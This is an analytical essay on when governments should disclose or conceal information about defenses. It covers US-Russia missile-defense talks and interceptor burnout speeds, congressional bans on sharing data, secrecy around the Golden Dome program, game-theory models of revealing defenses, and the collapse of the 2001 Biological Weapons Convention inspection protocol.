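The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The Bush administration then planned to put ten long-range interceptors in Poland and a tracking radar in the Czech Republic. It said the system would stop missiles from Iran, but Russia said the system was aimed at Russian missiles. In October 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice discussed with their Russian counterparts ways to reassure Russia, and in November the administration sent Moscow written proposals.

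On December 5 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained of "a serious rollback" from what Russia had heard in the talks. An American official replied that the Russians had "overly interpreted" the two secretaries' remarks and that both secretaries had personally approved the written text. The Arms Control Association's *Europe Anti-Missile Plan Faces Hard Sell* includes both accounts.

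| Subject | What Lavrov said the Americans had offered | What American officials said they had offered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the system | No working radar and no interceptors in their silos until a threat appeared | The United States might wait for clear evidence of a threat, but Russia would not have to agree that there was one |
| Russian presence | Permanent, at the European bases | Visits or a presence only if the host country consented |
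| Russia's role in the decision | A say in activating the system | Talks about how each side judged threats, but no Russian veto |

An empty silo is unusually good evidence because a visitor can see, without any technical data, that it holds no interceptor that could stop a Russian missile. But an inspector who came twice a year could confirm only that the silos were empty on those two days, which may be why a permanent presence mattered to Moscow.

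Gates and Rice went back to Moscow in March 2008 and repeated the offer to let Russian officials monitor or visit the bases. *U.S. Edges Closer to Europe Anti-Missile Deals* (Boese) describes one reported version in which designated staff from the Russian embassies in Prague and Warsaw could inspect the bases at short notice. This would have been a sensible compromise, because no Russians would have lived at the bases and the Americans could not have counted on having time to hide anything before an inspection.

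These visits would not have exposed much about the interceptors. The planned number was public, and visitors could not have judged a missile's speed by looking into its silo. The United States had not yet flight-tested this model. Visitors might have learned more about how to attack the bases, such as where the power came from and how many guards there were. That was a concern because Moscow had threatened to target the bases.

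The danger would have fallen mainly on the host countries, and both were uneasy about having Russians at military sites on their territory, which Soviet troops had left less than two decades earlier. Receiving Russian inspectors was also awkward for Poland because it valued the base as protection against Russia. Its foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, said that Poland did not feel directly threatened by Iran, and argued that the base would tie Polish and American security together for decades. Poland was asking for American help with its air defenses at the same time, partly because of the Russian threats.

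In Coe and Vaynman's two-state theory of inspections, the state that admits inspectors bears the risk. Here, Washington was offering access to sites in another country. Gates and Rice wanted some of the exposure to be mutual, since they had talked about placing American and Russian personnel at each other's missile-defense sites, but having an American officer at a Russian radar station would not have helped the Poles.

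Even if Warsaw and Prague had welcomed the inspectors, Moscow and Washington would still have disagreed about who controlled the system. Daniel Fried, the State Department's senior official for Europe, said that the United States would "not ask Russia's permission" to turn it on. Russia could have learned from visits that the system was about to start working, but visits would have given it no way to stop that. Another meeting in Budapest in December 2007 had settled nothing, and in September 2009 Obama canceled the plan before the bases were built.

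### What an interceptor's speed reveals

Obama dropped the planned Polish and Czech bases and decided instead to deploy a smaller interceptor, the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), first on ships and then at land sites in Romania and Poland. The Pentagon intended to introduce faster versions in stages, and the Russians turned their attention to how fast those versions would be flying when their motors burned out.

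After its motor burns out, an interceptor coasts. It can still steer a little, but it has no main motor left to speed it up, so its speed at burnout limits how far it can get before its target has passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile will pass 1,300 kilometers away, five minutes after the interceptor's motor stops. If we ignore gravity, an interceptor coasting at 3.5 kilometers per second covers 1,050 kilometers in that time and falls short, while one coasting at 5 kilometers per second covers 1,500 kilometers, which is far enough.

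Speed makes an even bigger difference to height. An interceptor that coasts straight up reaches a height of roughly v²/2g, where v is its speed at burnout and g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 620 kilometers at 3.5 kilometers per second and about 1,270 kilometers at 5. The formula leaves out air resistance and the weakening of gravity with height, but it shows why a modest increase in speed can allow an interceptor to reach a new class of missile.

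An attacker could use the same arithmetic to find routes that stay out of range. Riki Ellison, who headed a private group that campaigns for missile defense, argued in The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval* in March 2012 that with the speed and certain other technical data, Moscow could more easily develop countermeasures and pass the information to others. The other data matter because, to know which routes are safe, an attacker also needs to know where the radars are, how soon they detect a launch and how long the defender takes to fire.

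The Pentagon said it had not decided whether to tell Russia its interceptors' speed. It did rule out sharing telemetry, the measurements a missile sends back by radio during flight, and "hit-to-kill" technology, which lets an interceptor destroy a warhead by crashing into it. This distinction was sensible because Russia could use the speed to judge whether its missiles were safe, but it did not need to know how the interceptor finds a warhead, which would be valuable to anyone designing decoys. The Pentagon also hoped to gain from a deal, which might bring Russia's own radar stations into the defense.

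The United States had already let Russians see some classified information about its missile defenses. Aftergood (2017), in *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments*, quotes Vice Admiral James Syring, then the head of the Missile Defense Agency, on the agency's three requests between 2007 and 2011 for exceptions allowing it to disclose such information at flight tests. The committee in charge of these exceptions allowed the agency only to tell and show the Russians information under controlled conditions. Russians attended the tests in 2007 and 2010, but the agency did not invite them to the third, in August 2011.

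Syring's account is hard to reconcile with the testimony of his predecessor, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who told a House Armed Services Committee hearing in March 2012 that he had never received a request to release classified information to the Russians. O'Reilly may have meant only documents and technology, or only requests from outside his own agency. The earlier exceptions show that officials could disclose information to Russian visitors without giving them documents. Syring added that the agency had made no further requests for Russia after 2011, so the agency, which held the speed figure, does not seem to have formally asked to share it.

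### Congress and the law

Republicans in Congress objected well before the administration had decided anything. Representative Mike Turner, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for missile defense, accused the administration of "caving" in to Russia. He wanted Congress to protect both classified information and the American right to deploy defenses "without concern for Russia's posturing". The second aim had nothing to do with revealing gaps, so someone who held it would have opposed a concession to Russia even if the information was harmless.

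*Seeking the Right Balance in U.S.–Russia Missile Defense Cooperation*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called it "all too likely" that Russia would use access to American technology to undermine American defenses. It also raised concerns about Russia's record of passing military capabilities to countries such as Iran. But it said that a properly balanced cooperation agreement would be strongly in both countries' interest.

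At the March 2012 hearing, Brad Roberts, the Pentagon official in charge of missile defense policy, said limited sharing of "a certain kind" of classified information could help if the right rules were in place, and that the Bush administration had thought so too. *Obama mulls giving Moscow data on missile defense* (Wolf, 2012) reported this as a disclosure that the administration was considering the idea. The transcript shows that Roberts also said the two countries were making "no progress" on a defense technology agreement that the Bush administration had begun to negotiate. The Moscow Times took him to mean progress in persuading Russia to drop its opposition to the shield.

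The law at that time let the president share classified missile-defense information with Russia if he notified Congress 60 days beforehand, according to the text of Section 1244 of the defense act for 2012 in the Congressional Record (2011). Representative Mo Brooks told the hearing that the section prohibited such transfers. The notice had to describe the information, explain why sharing it served American security, and list anything Russia would share in return. It also had to explain how the government would keep the information from third parties, and how American defenses would be affected if third parties got it anyway.

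Brooks also quoted Obama as saying he would treat the section as "non-binding". In *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2012*, Obama (2011) had said more narrowly that he would do so if applying the section conflicted with his constitutional authority, and that he intended to keep Congress fully informed. Even so, the remark understandably made Republicans suspicious.

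They soon asked for a ban as well as notice. In May 2013, after Syring confirmed that officials were discussing whether to declassify the speed, The Moscow Times (2013) reported that Republicans were proposing to bar the administration from sharing classified missile-defense data with Russia. In November 2015 Congress wrote a ban into the permanent code of federal law. The ban was originally temporary. Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019) lists the main prohibitions as expiring at the start of 2021, and Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) shows that Congress moved the date to 2026.

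The current version of the ban, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions relating to missile defense information and systems*, has no expiry date, and since December 2024 it has covered China as well as Russia. The Pentagon may not spend money to give either country hit-to-kill technology, telemetry or classified missile-defense information. The ban also covers the velocity at burnout of interceptors and test targets. The law lists these velocities separately from classified information, so declassifying them would not by itself make them legal to share. An exception allows the United States to share early warning of missile launches.

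Congress has been less strict about visits. Under a 2021 law, Russians or Chinese may tour certain missile-defense sites, including land-based SM-3 sites like those in Romania and Poland. The defense secretary must first certify that the tour is in the national interest and that the visitors will receive no technical data, such as how fast the interceptors fly, and then wait 45 days.

### Would the speed have reassured Moscow?

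Without help, Russia might have been able to find out the speed of the SM-3s that were already flying. Radar can directly measure a missile's speed in flight, so a ship with radar in the right place during a test might have done it. A single test may not show a missile's top speed, but several would give a good idea of it.

A foreign ship could not have measured the faster missiles, because they had not yet flown. In 2012 engineers were still reviewing the design of one planned version, the Block IIA, which the Pentagon wanted to deploy in 2018. Its successor, the Block IIB, was at an even earlier stage, with three companies working on competing concepts.

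That left estimates, which were too imprecise to settle the argument. The journalist David Hoffman's rough figures for a planned interceptor imply a speed between 4.9 and 5.6 kilometers per second, a range from just below to well above the 5 kilometers per second that worried Russians.

An Iranian engineer planning for the worst, without knowing whether the interceptor flew at 4.9 or 5.6 kilometers per second, would have had to assume 5.6, which helped the United States. But a Russian general would have made the same assumption. An official figure near 4.9 might have reassured the general, but it would also have helped the engineer. A figure near 5.6 would have confirmed the general's fears, though it would have discouraged the engineer.

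Washington itself had already made the most alarming disclosure about the Block IIB. O'Reilly told Congress in writing that the agency was optimizing the missile to counter early types of intercontinental missile aimed at the United States. He meant Iranian missiles, and American officials argued that defenses in Europe did not cancel out Russia's nuclear deterrent. Russia's arsenal was far too large for a few dozen interceptors to stop, but Russia worried that the system might eventually become strong enough to undermine its deterrent. Moscow would have learned very little about that from a figure for the SM-3s already at sea.

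The Pentagon's design for the plan made this harder. Roberts told the House subcommittee that the plan was "an approach" rather than a fixed "architecture", and that most of the equipment could move between regions in a crisis. This flexibility was useful against Iran and North Korea, because nobody could know how many missiles they would have in the future. But it also meant that any description of the system's size and location might soon be out of date, even if Russia believed it.

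Only a limit on missile defenses could have dealt with fears about later interceptors, and Washington had ruled one out. In April 2012, Brad Roberts told the Senate that the United States sought cooperation with Russia while making clear that it "would not accept constraints on missile defense" and would carry out all four stages of its plan (*Statement of Dr. Brad Roberts*, 2012). He reported no breakthroughs. The American condition suggests that Moscow was asking for constraints, as Gorbachev had in the 1980s.

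Events in 2013 provided a rough test of how much the interceptors' speed mattered to Russia. In March the administration canceled the Block IIB, the fastest interceptor and the one designed to catch intercontinental missiles. This should have reassured Russia more than any speed figure could have. Yet in May, according to The Moscow Times, Russia still said that missile defense stood in the way of nuclear reductions. A later president could have revived the missile, and Russia may have had other reasons for resisting further cuts. But if canceling the fastest interceptor did not satisfy Moscow, revealing the speed of a slower one probably would not have either.

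Congress's fear of exposing the interceptors' weaknesses hindered the release of their speed and eventually led to legal restrictions, but removing this obstacle would probably not have produced a deal with Moscow. A binding speed limit might have had a better chance and would have required less disclosure. If a treaty had capped interceptors at 5 kilometers per second, inspectors would have had to confirm only that they were no faster, and their exact speed could have stayed secret. Some risk would have remained, because Iran could have learned the maximum speed of interceptors in Europe from the treaty.

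## Secrecy about missile-defense tests and Golden Dome

While Congress was limiting what Russia could learn about American missile defenses, the Pentagon was also telling Americans less about them. In 2002 it classified details of the decoys in its tests, and in 2018 it stopped publishing the test schedule. In 2025 and 2026 it withheld most of its plan for Golden Dome, the shield that President Trump wants to build over the whole country. Officials said they were keeping the information from attackers. Critics suspected officials were also hiding how badly the defenses worked or how much they would cost.

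### Decoys and test dates

America's long-range interceptors try to hit a warhead in the middle of its flight, above the atmosphere. With no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, a balloon can travel alongside a warhead, and the interceptor has to distinguish the two. An attacker would want to know which decoys it can't tell from a warhead.

In early June 2002 the Missile Defense Agency began to classify this information. Its director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, explained why in the Department of Defense's *Lt. Gen Kadish Special Briefing on Missile Defense* (2002). He said testing had reached the point where the agency's methods for dealing with decoys might become part of a working defense, and he would not give adversaries "a free ride". Congress and other officials who needed the results would still get them. Kadish told reporters that the latest test had included three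 decoys of different classes and that later tests would include balloons and replicas, but the number of decoys the system could eventually handle would stay secret.

It made sense to keep secret which balloons had worked against this interceptor, because missile designers already knew about balloons but didn't know those results.

The physicists Lewis and Gronlund replied in *Debunking the Missile Defense Agency's 'Endgame Success' Argument* that secrecy would stop outsiders from checking the agency's claims, and they had just found one that needed checking. Kadish had told Congress that interceptors usually failed early in a test, for mundane reasons. He said that those reaching the "endgame", in which the interceptor finds its target and steers into it, had hit 22 times out of 25, or 88 percent. Lewis and Gronlund found six more endgame failures in press reports, testimony and official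 documents, which lowered the rate to 22 out of 31, or 71 percent. They also objected to his including short-range defenses that work inside the atmosphere. Without those, the endgame rate was 11 out of 18, and only 11 of all 27 tests had ended in a hit.

One of the six is debatable because the part of the interceptor meant to strike the target had lost battery power on release. But another was a fault in the sensor's cooling system, much like a failure that Kadish himself had counted.

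A third test, from 1992, supports both sides' arguments. The target flew with a balloon about 20 meters away, and the interceptor passed between them. Planners had allowed 0.8 seconds for the final maneuver, but it needed at least 0.9. With these timings, Lewis and Gronlund could show that the failure occurred in the endgame. A decoy designer could also learn from them that delaying the interceptor's choice of target by a tenth of a second might be enough to make it miss.

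A reporter at Kadish's briefing said the new policy would leave little public except whether a test had hit or missed, and Kadish did not dispute this. Outsiders could still work out the overall success rate, but they would have trouble sorting the failures by cause, and Kadish's optimism depended on the causes. The agency did not always keep the causes secret, and officials later publicly explained why a test in December 2010 had failed.

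The 2018 decision is harder to defend. Earlier budget documents had listed the aims and timing of planned flight tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DOD Classifies Missile Defense Flight Test Plans*, Lieutenant General Sam Greaves, then the agency's director, said the Pentagon would no longer give such details in advance "beyond the required safety notifications". Those notifications tell ships and aircraft to stay clear, so a foreign intelligence service would still learn of a test shortly beforehand. The real benefit is that it would have less time to get a radar ship into position. But the public could no longer see from the budget that a test had slipped by a year or lost one of its aims. The agency also gave no specific account of the harm the old schedules had done.

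### The unpublished plan

Decoys and dates were details of a system whose size was public. For Golden Dome, the Pentagon withheld the size as well.

In January 2025 Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which meant Russia and China as well as North Korea. In May he put the price at $175 billion. Novelly (2026) recalls in *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* that the Pentagon forbade its officials to talk about the program in 2025. By spring 2026 the official price had risen to $185 billion, and nobody had said publicly what the money would buy.

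At a hearing on April 27, 2026, Senator Angus King asked General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, what would stop missiles coming from China. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Guetlein spoke of "an array of effectors and an array of sensors". Effectors are whatever destroys or disables the missile. When King pressed him, Guetlein said he could not discuss the effectors or the "magazine depth", meaning how many shots the defense would have. Deb Fischer, the subcommittee's chair, had heard more in classified meetings.

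Officials were much more open about present weaknesses. Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told the senators that the existing system was a single layer designed to stop a small North Korean attack, and that the country had no defense against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles. This disclosed a gap that the Pentagon did not expect to start closing until 2028. But Russia and China presumably knew about it already, and Berkowitz was there to explain why Congress should pay for something better.

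The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, had no plan to work from, so it designed its own system that would broadly do what Trump's order asked. On May 12 CBO estimated that building the system and running it for 20 years would cost about $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. Most of the money would go on 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors to attack missiles while their engines were still burning. The system also included three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each and four with 48 smaller ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Without the space-based interceptors, the cost would fall to $448 billion, but the system would no longer meet the terms of the order.

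Two days later Guetlein said that CBO had priced the wrong system. He complained that its analysts "didn't come and ask us what we're building" (Defense One, 2026), and added that his office had released little information publicly "because the intelligence threat is so high". But on August 19 David Mosher, who heads CBO's national security work, said that CBO had asked for briefings and received none. Both men could be right if CBO asked only after publishing its estimate. In May CBO declined to say whether it had contacted the Pentagon.

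According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), Mosher also said that a briefing probably would not have changed the estimate, because CBO was pricing the president's order and not the Pentagon's plan. So secrecy did not create the trillion-dollar difference, but it left the public unable to explain it. The Pentagon might have found cheaper technology, might be planning a smaller system, or might be paying for part of the system from other budgets.

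On June 17, ten members of Congress, all Democrats except the independent Bernie Sanders, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Rep. Beyer, 2026). They accepted that the Pentagon might withhold design details or the performance of particular systems, but saw "no reasonable justification" for hiding the mission or the number of interceptors. They asked how many missiles the system was meant to stop, how it would work against countermeasures such as nuclear explosions in space, and which parts of the plan would stay secret.

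Breaking Defense found members of both parties angry about unanswered questions, including which areas Golden Dome would cover. Fischer, a Republican who supports the program, said its backers needed to win more support in Congress by providing information, according to Defense Daily's *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*.

The lawmakers were right that a government can disclose the mission, since saying whom it wants to defend against doesn't help anyone get past the defense. Disclosing the number of interceptors is more dangerous than they acknowledged.

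### Why the total can be the gap

A country that has 40 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead can engage ten warheads, so an eleventh would meet no defense. From these numbers, a rival with 300 warheads learns that nearly all of them would get through, and one with 15 learns that it should send at least eleven together.

Defenders fire more than once at each warhead because interceptors can miss. If each shot has a chance *p* of hitting, and one miss does not make another more likely, a warhead survives *s* shots with probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. The table assumes that *p* is 0.6 and that the attacker sends exactly as many warheads as the 40 interceptors can engage.

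| Shots at each warhead | Warheads engaged | Chance that a given warhead gets through | Chance of stopping all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | Almost none |
| 2 | 20 | 16% | 3% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.6% | 77% |

The number of interceptors is therefore only part of what an attacker needs to know. An attacker who knows only that there are 40 interceptors has to send 41 warheads to be sure that one goes unopposed, while an attacker who also knows that the defender fires four at each warhead needs to send only 11. The table overstates how well the defense works, because a design fault could make all four shots miss together.

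Decoys also use up capacity. If the interceptors cannot distinguish a warhead from a balloon, one missile carrying a warhead and nine balloons presents ten targets and uses up all 40 interceptors. In this sense, the decoy count that Kadish wanted to keep secret was also a measure of capacity.

Disclosing the same firing rule could reassure a large nuclear power that it could still retaliate after a first strike. In the earlier example, a country struck first had 30 warheads left, and 40 interceptors that never missed could stop them all. If the defender has to fire four interceptors at each warhead, it can engage only ten of the 30, and the other 20 get through. But the disclosure would also show the small power how to attack.

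CBO's hypothetical system has the same kind of limit. Interceptors in low orbit have only three to five minutes to hit a missile before its engines stop, and most of them are out of range at any given moment. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, CBO needed 7,800 satellites to keep about 20 within reach of a launch site. With two interceptors assigned to each missile, those 20 could engage ten missiles. If a country launched eleven from one area at the same time, at least one would get past this layer, though ground-based interceptors could still try to stop it.

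According to CBO, a regional power might respond by building more missiles or better countermeasures. Russia or China could already overwhelm the system, but might still build more missiles to make sure they always could.

A government could not hide the size of such a constellation for long, because other countries and independent observers can track satellites. Secrecy about the number would mostly keep rivals from learning it before deployment. An attacker would still want to know how fast the interceptors flew and how quickly they could launch, so their burnout speed would matter as much as it had to Moscow in 2013.

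Rivals can learn about Golden Dome even from its published budget. CBO estimated that the average satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years. Keeping 7,800 in orbit for ten years would therefore take about 15,600 satellites and cost roughly $340 billion, almost twice the Pentagon's price for all of Golden Dome over a similar period. Anyone who trusts CBO's prices can conclude that the Pentagon is planning a much smaller space layer, or none. Guetlein says those prices are based on old technology. Defense One (2026) reports that he has also told Congress that space-based interceptors will not go into production if they prove unaffordable.

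Disclosing a loose upper limit on Golden Dome's capacity would be safer than disclosing the exact figure. The Pentagon could promise, for example, that the system would never be able to engage more than 100 warheads. Russia and China could each launch hundreds of long-range missiles, so they would know that a full attack would succeed, but North Korea would not learn whether the real figure was 20 or 80. The promise would not remove Russian and Chinese fears of a US first strike, since a defense that could engage 100 warheads might stop the few that survived one. Washington would also have to accept a limit on its defenses, which it has not done since it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

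### What the Pentagon has said since

The Pentagon began to say a little more in late summer. In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), an official explained that the first large tests had dealt with software and with the links between sensors and weapons. On September 17, Guetlein gave the first public details of how the Pentagon would realistically carry out Trump's order, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The priority was to stop "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders.

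Guetlein described two stages. The first, due by 2028, will connect existing defenses to deal with these smaller attacks. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Berkowitz had already listed rogue and decapitation attacks among other threats in April, so what Guetlein newly disclosed was mainly the order of priority and what each stage would contain. He still did not say how many missiles either stage could stop.

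DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had passed several tests "with flying colors", but that few specifics were available. The Pentagon now had a "defined architecture" but did not publish it. Senate appropriators asked for an independent cost estimate to be sent to the defense committees within 90 days of their bill becoming law. That would be a reasonable compromise, since committees can read a classified estimate without showing North Korea how many interceptors to expect.

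Guetlein's priorities might have reassured Russia and China a little, since defending against a small attack is much less threatening than Trump's promise of "forever ending the missile threat". But the second stage remained open-ended, and the administration was not trying very hard to reassure anyone. In April Berkowitz had told King that stability could not depend on American society being vulnerable to retaliation, and that Russian and Chinese objections were really meant to hold back American defenses. An official who believes this has little reason to look for a disclosure that would satisfy Moscow.

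Washington was more interested in deterrence, so in September the Space Force revealed that it already operated weapons in orbit. *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit* (Dinner, 2026) quotes the official explanation, "Our aim is deterrence".

Russia used the admission as evidence of bad intentions. On October 21, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that Golden Dome showed the aggressive direction of American activity in space. He called recent American statements about orbital weapons the first public confirmation that the United States had them, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МД* (2026). Vorontsov objected to putting any weapons in space, so disclosing the exact number of interceptors would not have answered his complaint.

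On November 19 the presidents of Russia, the United States and China declared in Shenzhen that they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms-control talks. In Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) he argues that new kinds of weapons make it rash to judge security by nuclear arms alone. Those weapons could include missile defenses in space, though he did not name Golden Dome. On December 4 Russia's foreign ministry warned in a statement about weapons tests that American steps in space were bringing the world close to a point of no return, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД России высказался о деструктивных шагах США в космической сфере* (2026).

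In October, China fired an interceptor of its own from a satellite at a missile launched from Earth, according to a Reuters report described in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026). It is unclear whether the weapon hit anything. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on December 5 that China had tested a space-based missile defense weapon, and said it had tried to disguise the test with a launch from the ground (Altman, 2026, *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander*). The satellite had been in orbit since March, and work on it must have started well before that, so the test may not have been a response to Golden Dome.

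American officials reacted to the test much as Russia had reacted to Golden Dome. They pointed out that a weapon able to hit a missile might also hit a satellite, and Paparo called the test "a challenge we must answer". China had said nothing about the weapon in advance, while the United States had advertised its own, but neither approach persuaded a rival that interceptors in orbit were only for defense.

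### When it pays to show a defense

The Space Force presumably expected to gain more by talking about its orbital weapons than by hiding them. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long use Cold War cases to study this choice for capabilities that work partly because a rival does not know about them. Such a capability may help win a war, but it cannot deter one while it remains secret. If a state reveals it, the rival may become more cautious but may also look for a countermeasure.

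Green and Long argue that the decision to reveal or hide a capability depends mainly on how well the rival could respond and how unique the capability is. A state can reveal a capability if the rival can do little about it, or if the state has other ways of doing the same job. It should hide a capability that is easy to counter and hard to replace.

Kadish's case for secrecy fits this well because a rival can change its decoys fairly cheaply, while the defender may have only one good way of telling them from warheads. The case for keeping interceptor numbers secret is less clear-cut. Russia already has enough missiles to overwhelm the defense, so it would gain little military advantage from an exact figure. A smaller country would have to build more missiles, which might take years. If Golden Dome really has several layers that can stand in for one another, as Guetlein told the Senate, the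 Pentagon could also safely disclose one of them.

But Green and Long ask when a display will impress a rival, which is a different aim from reassurance. The orbital weapons supported Vorontsov's argument better the more impressive they looked.

In *Choosing What to Protect* (2007), Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson model a defender that prefers to make its choices public. The defender divides its resources among several places without knowing exactly which of them the attacker values most. The attacker sees where the protection is and then picks a target. Protecting one place makes attacks on the others more likely, so the defender can steer the attacker toward places where an attack would do less harm.

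A simplified example shows why. In it, the defender knows what the attacker wants and has one battery of interceptors, which can protect either a city or a depot. An attack succeeds 20 percent of the time against a protected place and 80 percent against an unprotected one. The defender values the city at 100 and the depot at 10, while the attacker values them at 100 and 30.

If the attacker can see that the battery is beside the city, it expects to gain 20 by attacking the city and 24 by attacking the depot. It therefore attacks the depot, and the defender's expected loss is 8. If the battery's position is secret, the defender is tempted to move it to the depot whenever it expects an attack there. The attacker knows this and sometimes attacks the city instead. When neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the attacker chooses the city about one time in eleven, and the defender's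 expected loss rises to about 9.1. The loss is higher under secrecy because the defender can no longer prove that the city is protected.

This partly supports the lawmakers who wanted to know which areas Golden Dome would cover. Guetlein says it will protect the whole country, including Alaska and Hawaii. If he is right, a map would show attackers no unprotected areas and might discourage them. If he is wrong, publishing the map would steer an attack toward the unprotected places, and no government could treat an American town like the depot in the example. The model also covers only the location of defenses, not saturation.

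Bier and her colleagues also assume that the defender has no private knowledge of its own weak points. Robert Powell drops this assumption in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007). In his model, the defender knows how vulnerable each site is, while the attacker sees only how much protection each one gets. Extra protection makes a weak site safer, but it can also reveal to the attacker which site is weak.

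Suppose two power plants look the same from outside, but one has a hidden flaw. An attack would succeed 80 percent of the time at the flawed plant and 40 percent of the time at the other, so an attacker who cannot tell them apart succeeds 60 percent of the time on average. The owner can afford guards who would lower the chance of success by 10 percentage points at one plant. If the owner always sends them to the flawed plant, the attacker learns where the flaw is and succeeds 70 percent of the time, which is worse than having no guards. Dividing the guards equally between the plants does not reveal which one is flawed and lowers the average to 55 percent.

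Powell finds that when weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, the defender should spend as if it did not know which were weak. This can change when extra protection does much more good at a weak site. Suppose the owner could cut an attack's chance of success at the flawed plant from 80 percent to 30. The attacker would infer the flaw from the added protection but would turn to the other plant, where it would succeed 40 percent of the time. The owner would be better off despite revealing the flaw.

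In the June letter, the lawmakers asked whether the Pentagon would propose a new interceptor site on the East Coast. If it did, a rival might conclude, years before the new interceptors were ready, that American planners had found a weakness in the defenses there. Powell's result suggests that the Pentagon should build the site only if it would greatly improve the defense or if the weakness were already common knowledge. New defenses against hypersonic weapons would reveal much less, because Berkowitz had already told the Senate that the United States had no defense against them.

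## Biodefense research and the failed inspection treaty of 2001

Defending a country against biological weapons requires studying them, which can look to outsiders like preparing to make them. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, points out that the same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which one a laboratory is working on. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, allows defensive work, so whether research is permitted depends on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. For example, a country may keep small amounts of a dangerous agent to study how to protect people against it, as the Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, explained in a briefing that FAS (2001) reproduced.

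Gaps in biodefense are also unusually easy to exploit. An attacker may have to build more missiles or better decoys to get past missile interceptors, but an attacker who learns which diseases a country cannot detect or treat only has to choose one of them. Suppose a country can treat six of the ten diseases an attacker might use. An attacker choosing at random has a 60 percent chance of picking a treatable disease, while one who has seen a list of the country's treatments can avoid all six. New vaccines and treatments often take years to develop, so the list would stay useful for a long time.

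Answering a rival's questions about biodefense research honestly can be dangerous. If the rival asks why a laboratory is working on a certain germ, an honest answer may reveal that the country's vaccine might not stop it.

### The draft protocol

The convention came with no system for checking whether countries obey it. Its members began negotiating one in 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. By 2001 the talks' chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

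The draft protocol had three main parts, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Countries would have to declare certain facilities and activities that could serve peaceful or hostile purposes. Inspectors would make routine visits to declared facilities without needing evidence of wrongdoing. Any member could also request a short-notice challenge investigation of a suspicious facility or a suspected attack. A permanent secretariat would collect the declarations and carry out the visits and investigations, according to the Arms Control Association.

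The negotiators mainly wanted these measures to make cheating harder by providing more information about facilities that a government could misuse, and access to them. They did not expect the measures to prove that a country was complying.

### The American refusal

On July 25, 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. He gave three main reasons (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

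Mahley's longest argument was that the protocol would not catch cheats. Inspectors can check a ban on chemical weapons because the ingredients come from a limited number of recognizable plants. But almost any biological facility of any size could switch to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. The protocol would have required countries to declare an almost random selection of these, and inspectors would have visited only some of the declared ones. If a country had 5,000 relevant facilities, declared 500 and received visits at 50, a weapons program at a randomly chosen facility would have a 1 percent chance of a visit. A country that was cheating would instead choose a facility it did not have to declare. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those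 would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

Mahley's second reason was the risk to national security, especially biodefense. The United States had described a more extensive biodefense program than any other country in the talks, so he thought it had the most to lose. He argued that a cheat could hide a weapons program in any biodefense work that countries were allowed to leave undeclared, but that declaring all of it would pose a "truly unbearable" risk to sensitive information. He did not say which information he meant. It could have included gaps in defenses, such as a germ that American detectors would miss, research methods, or intelligence about other countries' weapons.

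The third reason was the risk to company secrets. A visitor might infer from a factory's total capacity how large a market its owner expected, and from the layout of its equipment how the owner kept costs down. The draft let companies protect such information during visits, but a competitor or hostile government could then ask what they were hiding, and the companies might have to reveal the secret to answer the accusation.

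Mahley also rejected some countries' demand to abolish separate export controls once the protocol was in force, and he doubted the Senate would approve the text. The dispute over export controls suggests the talks might have failed even if Washington had accepted inspections.

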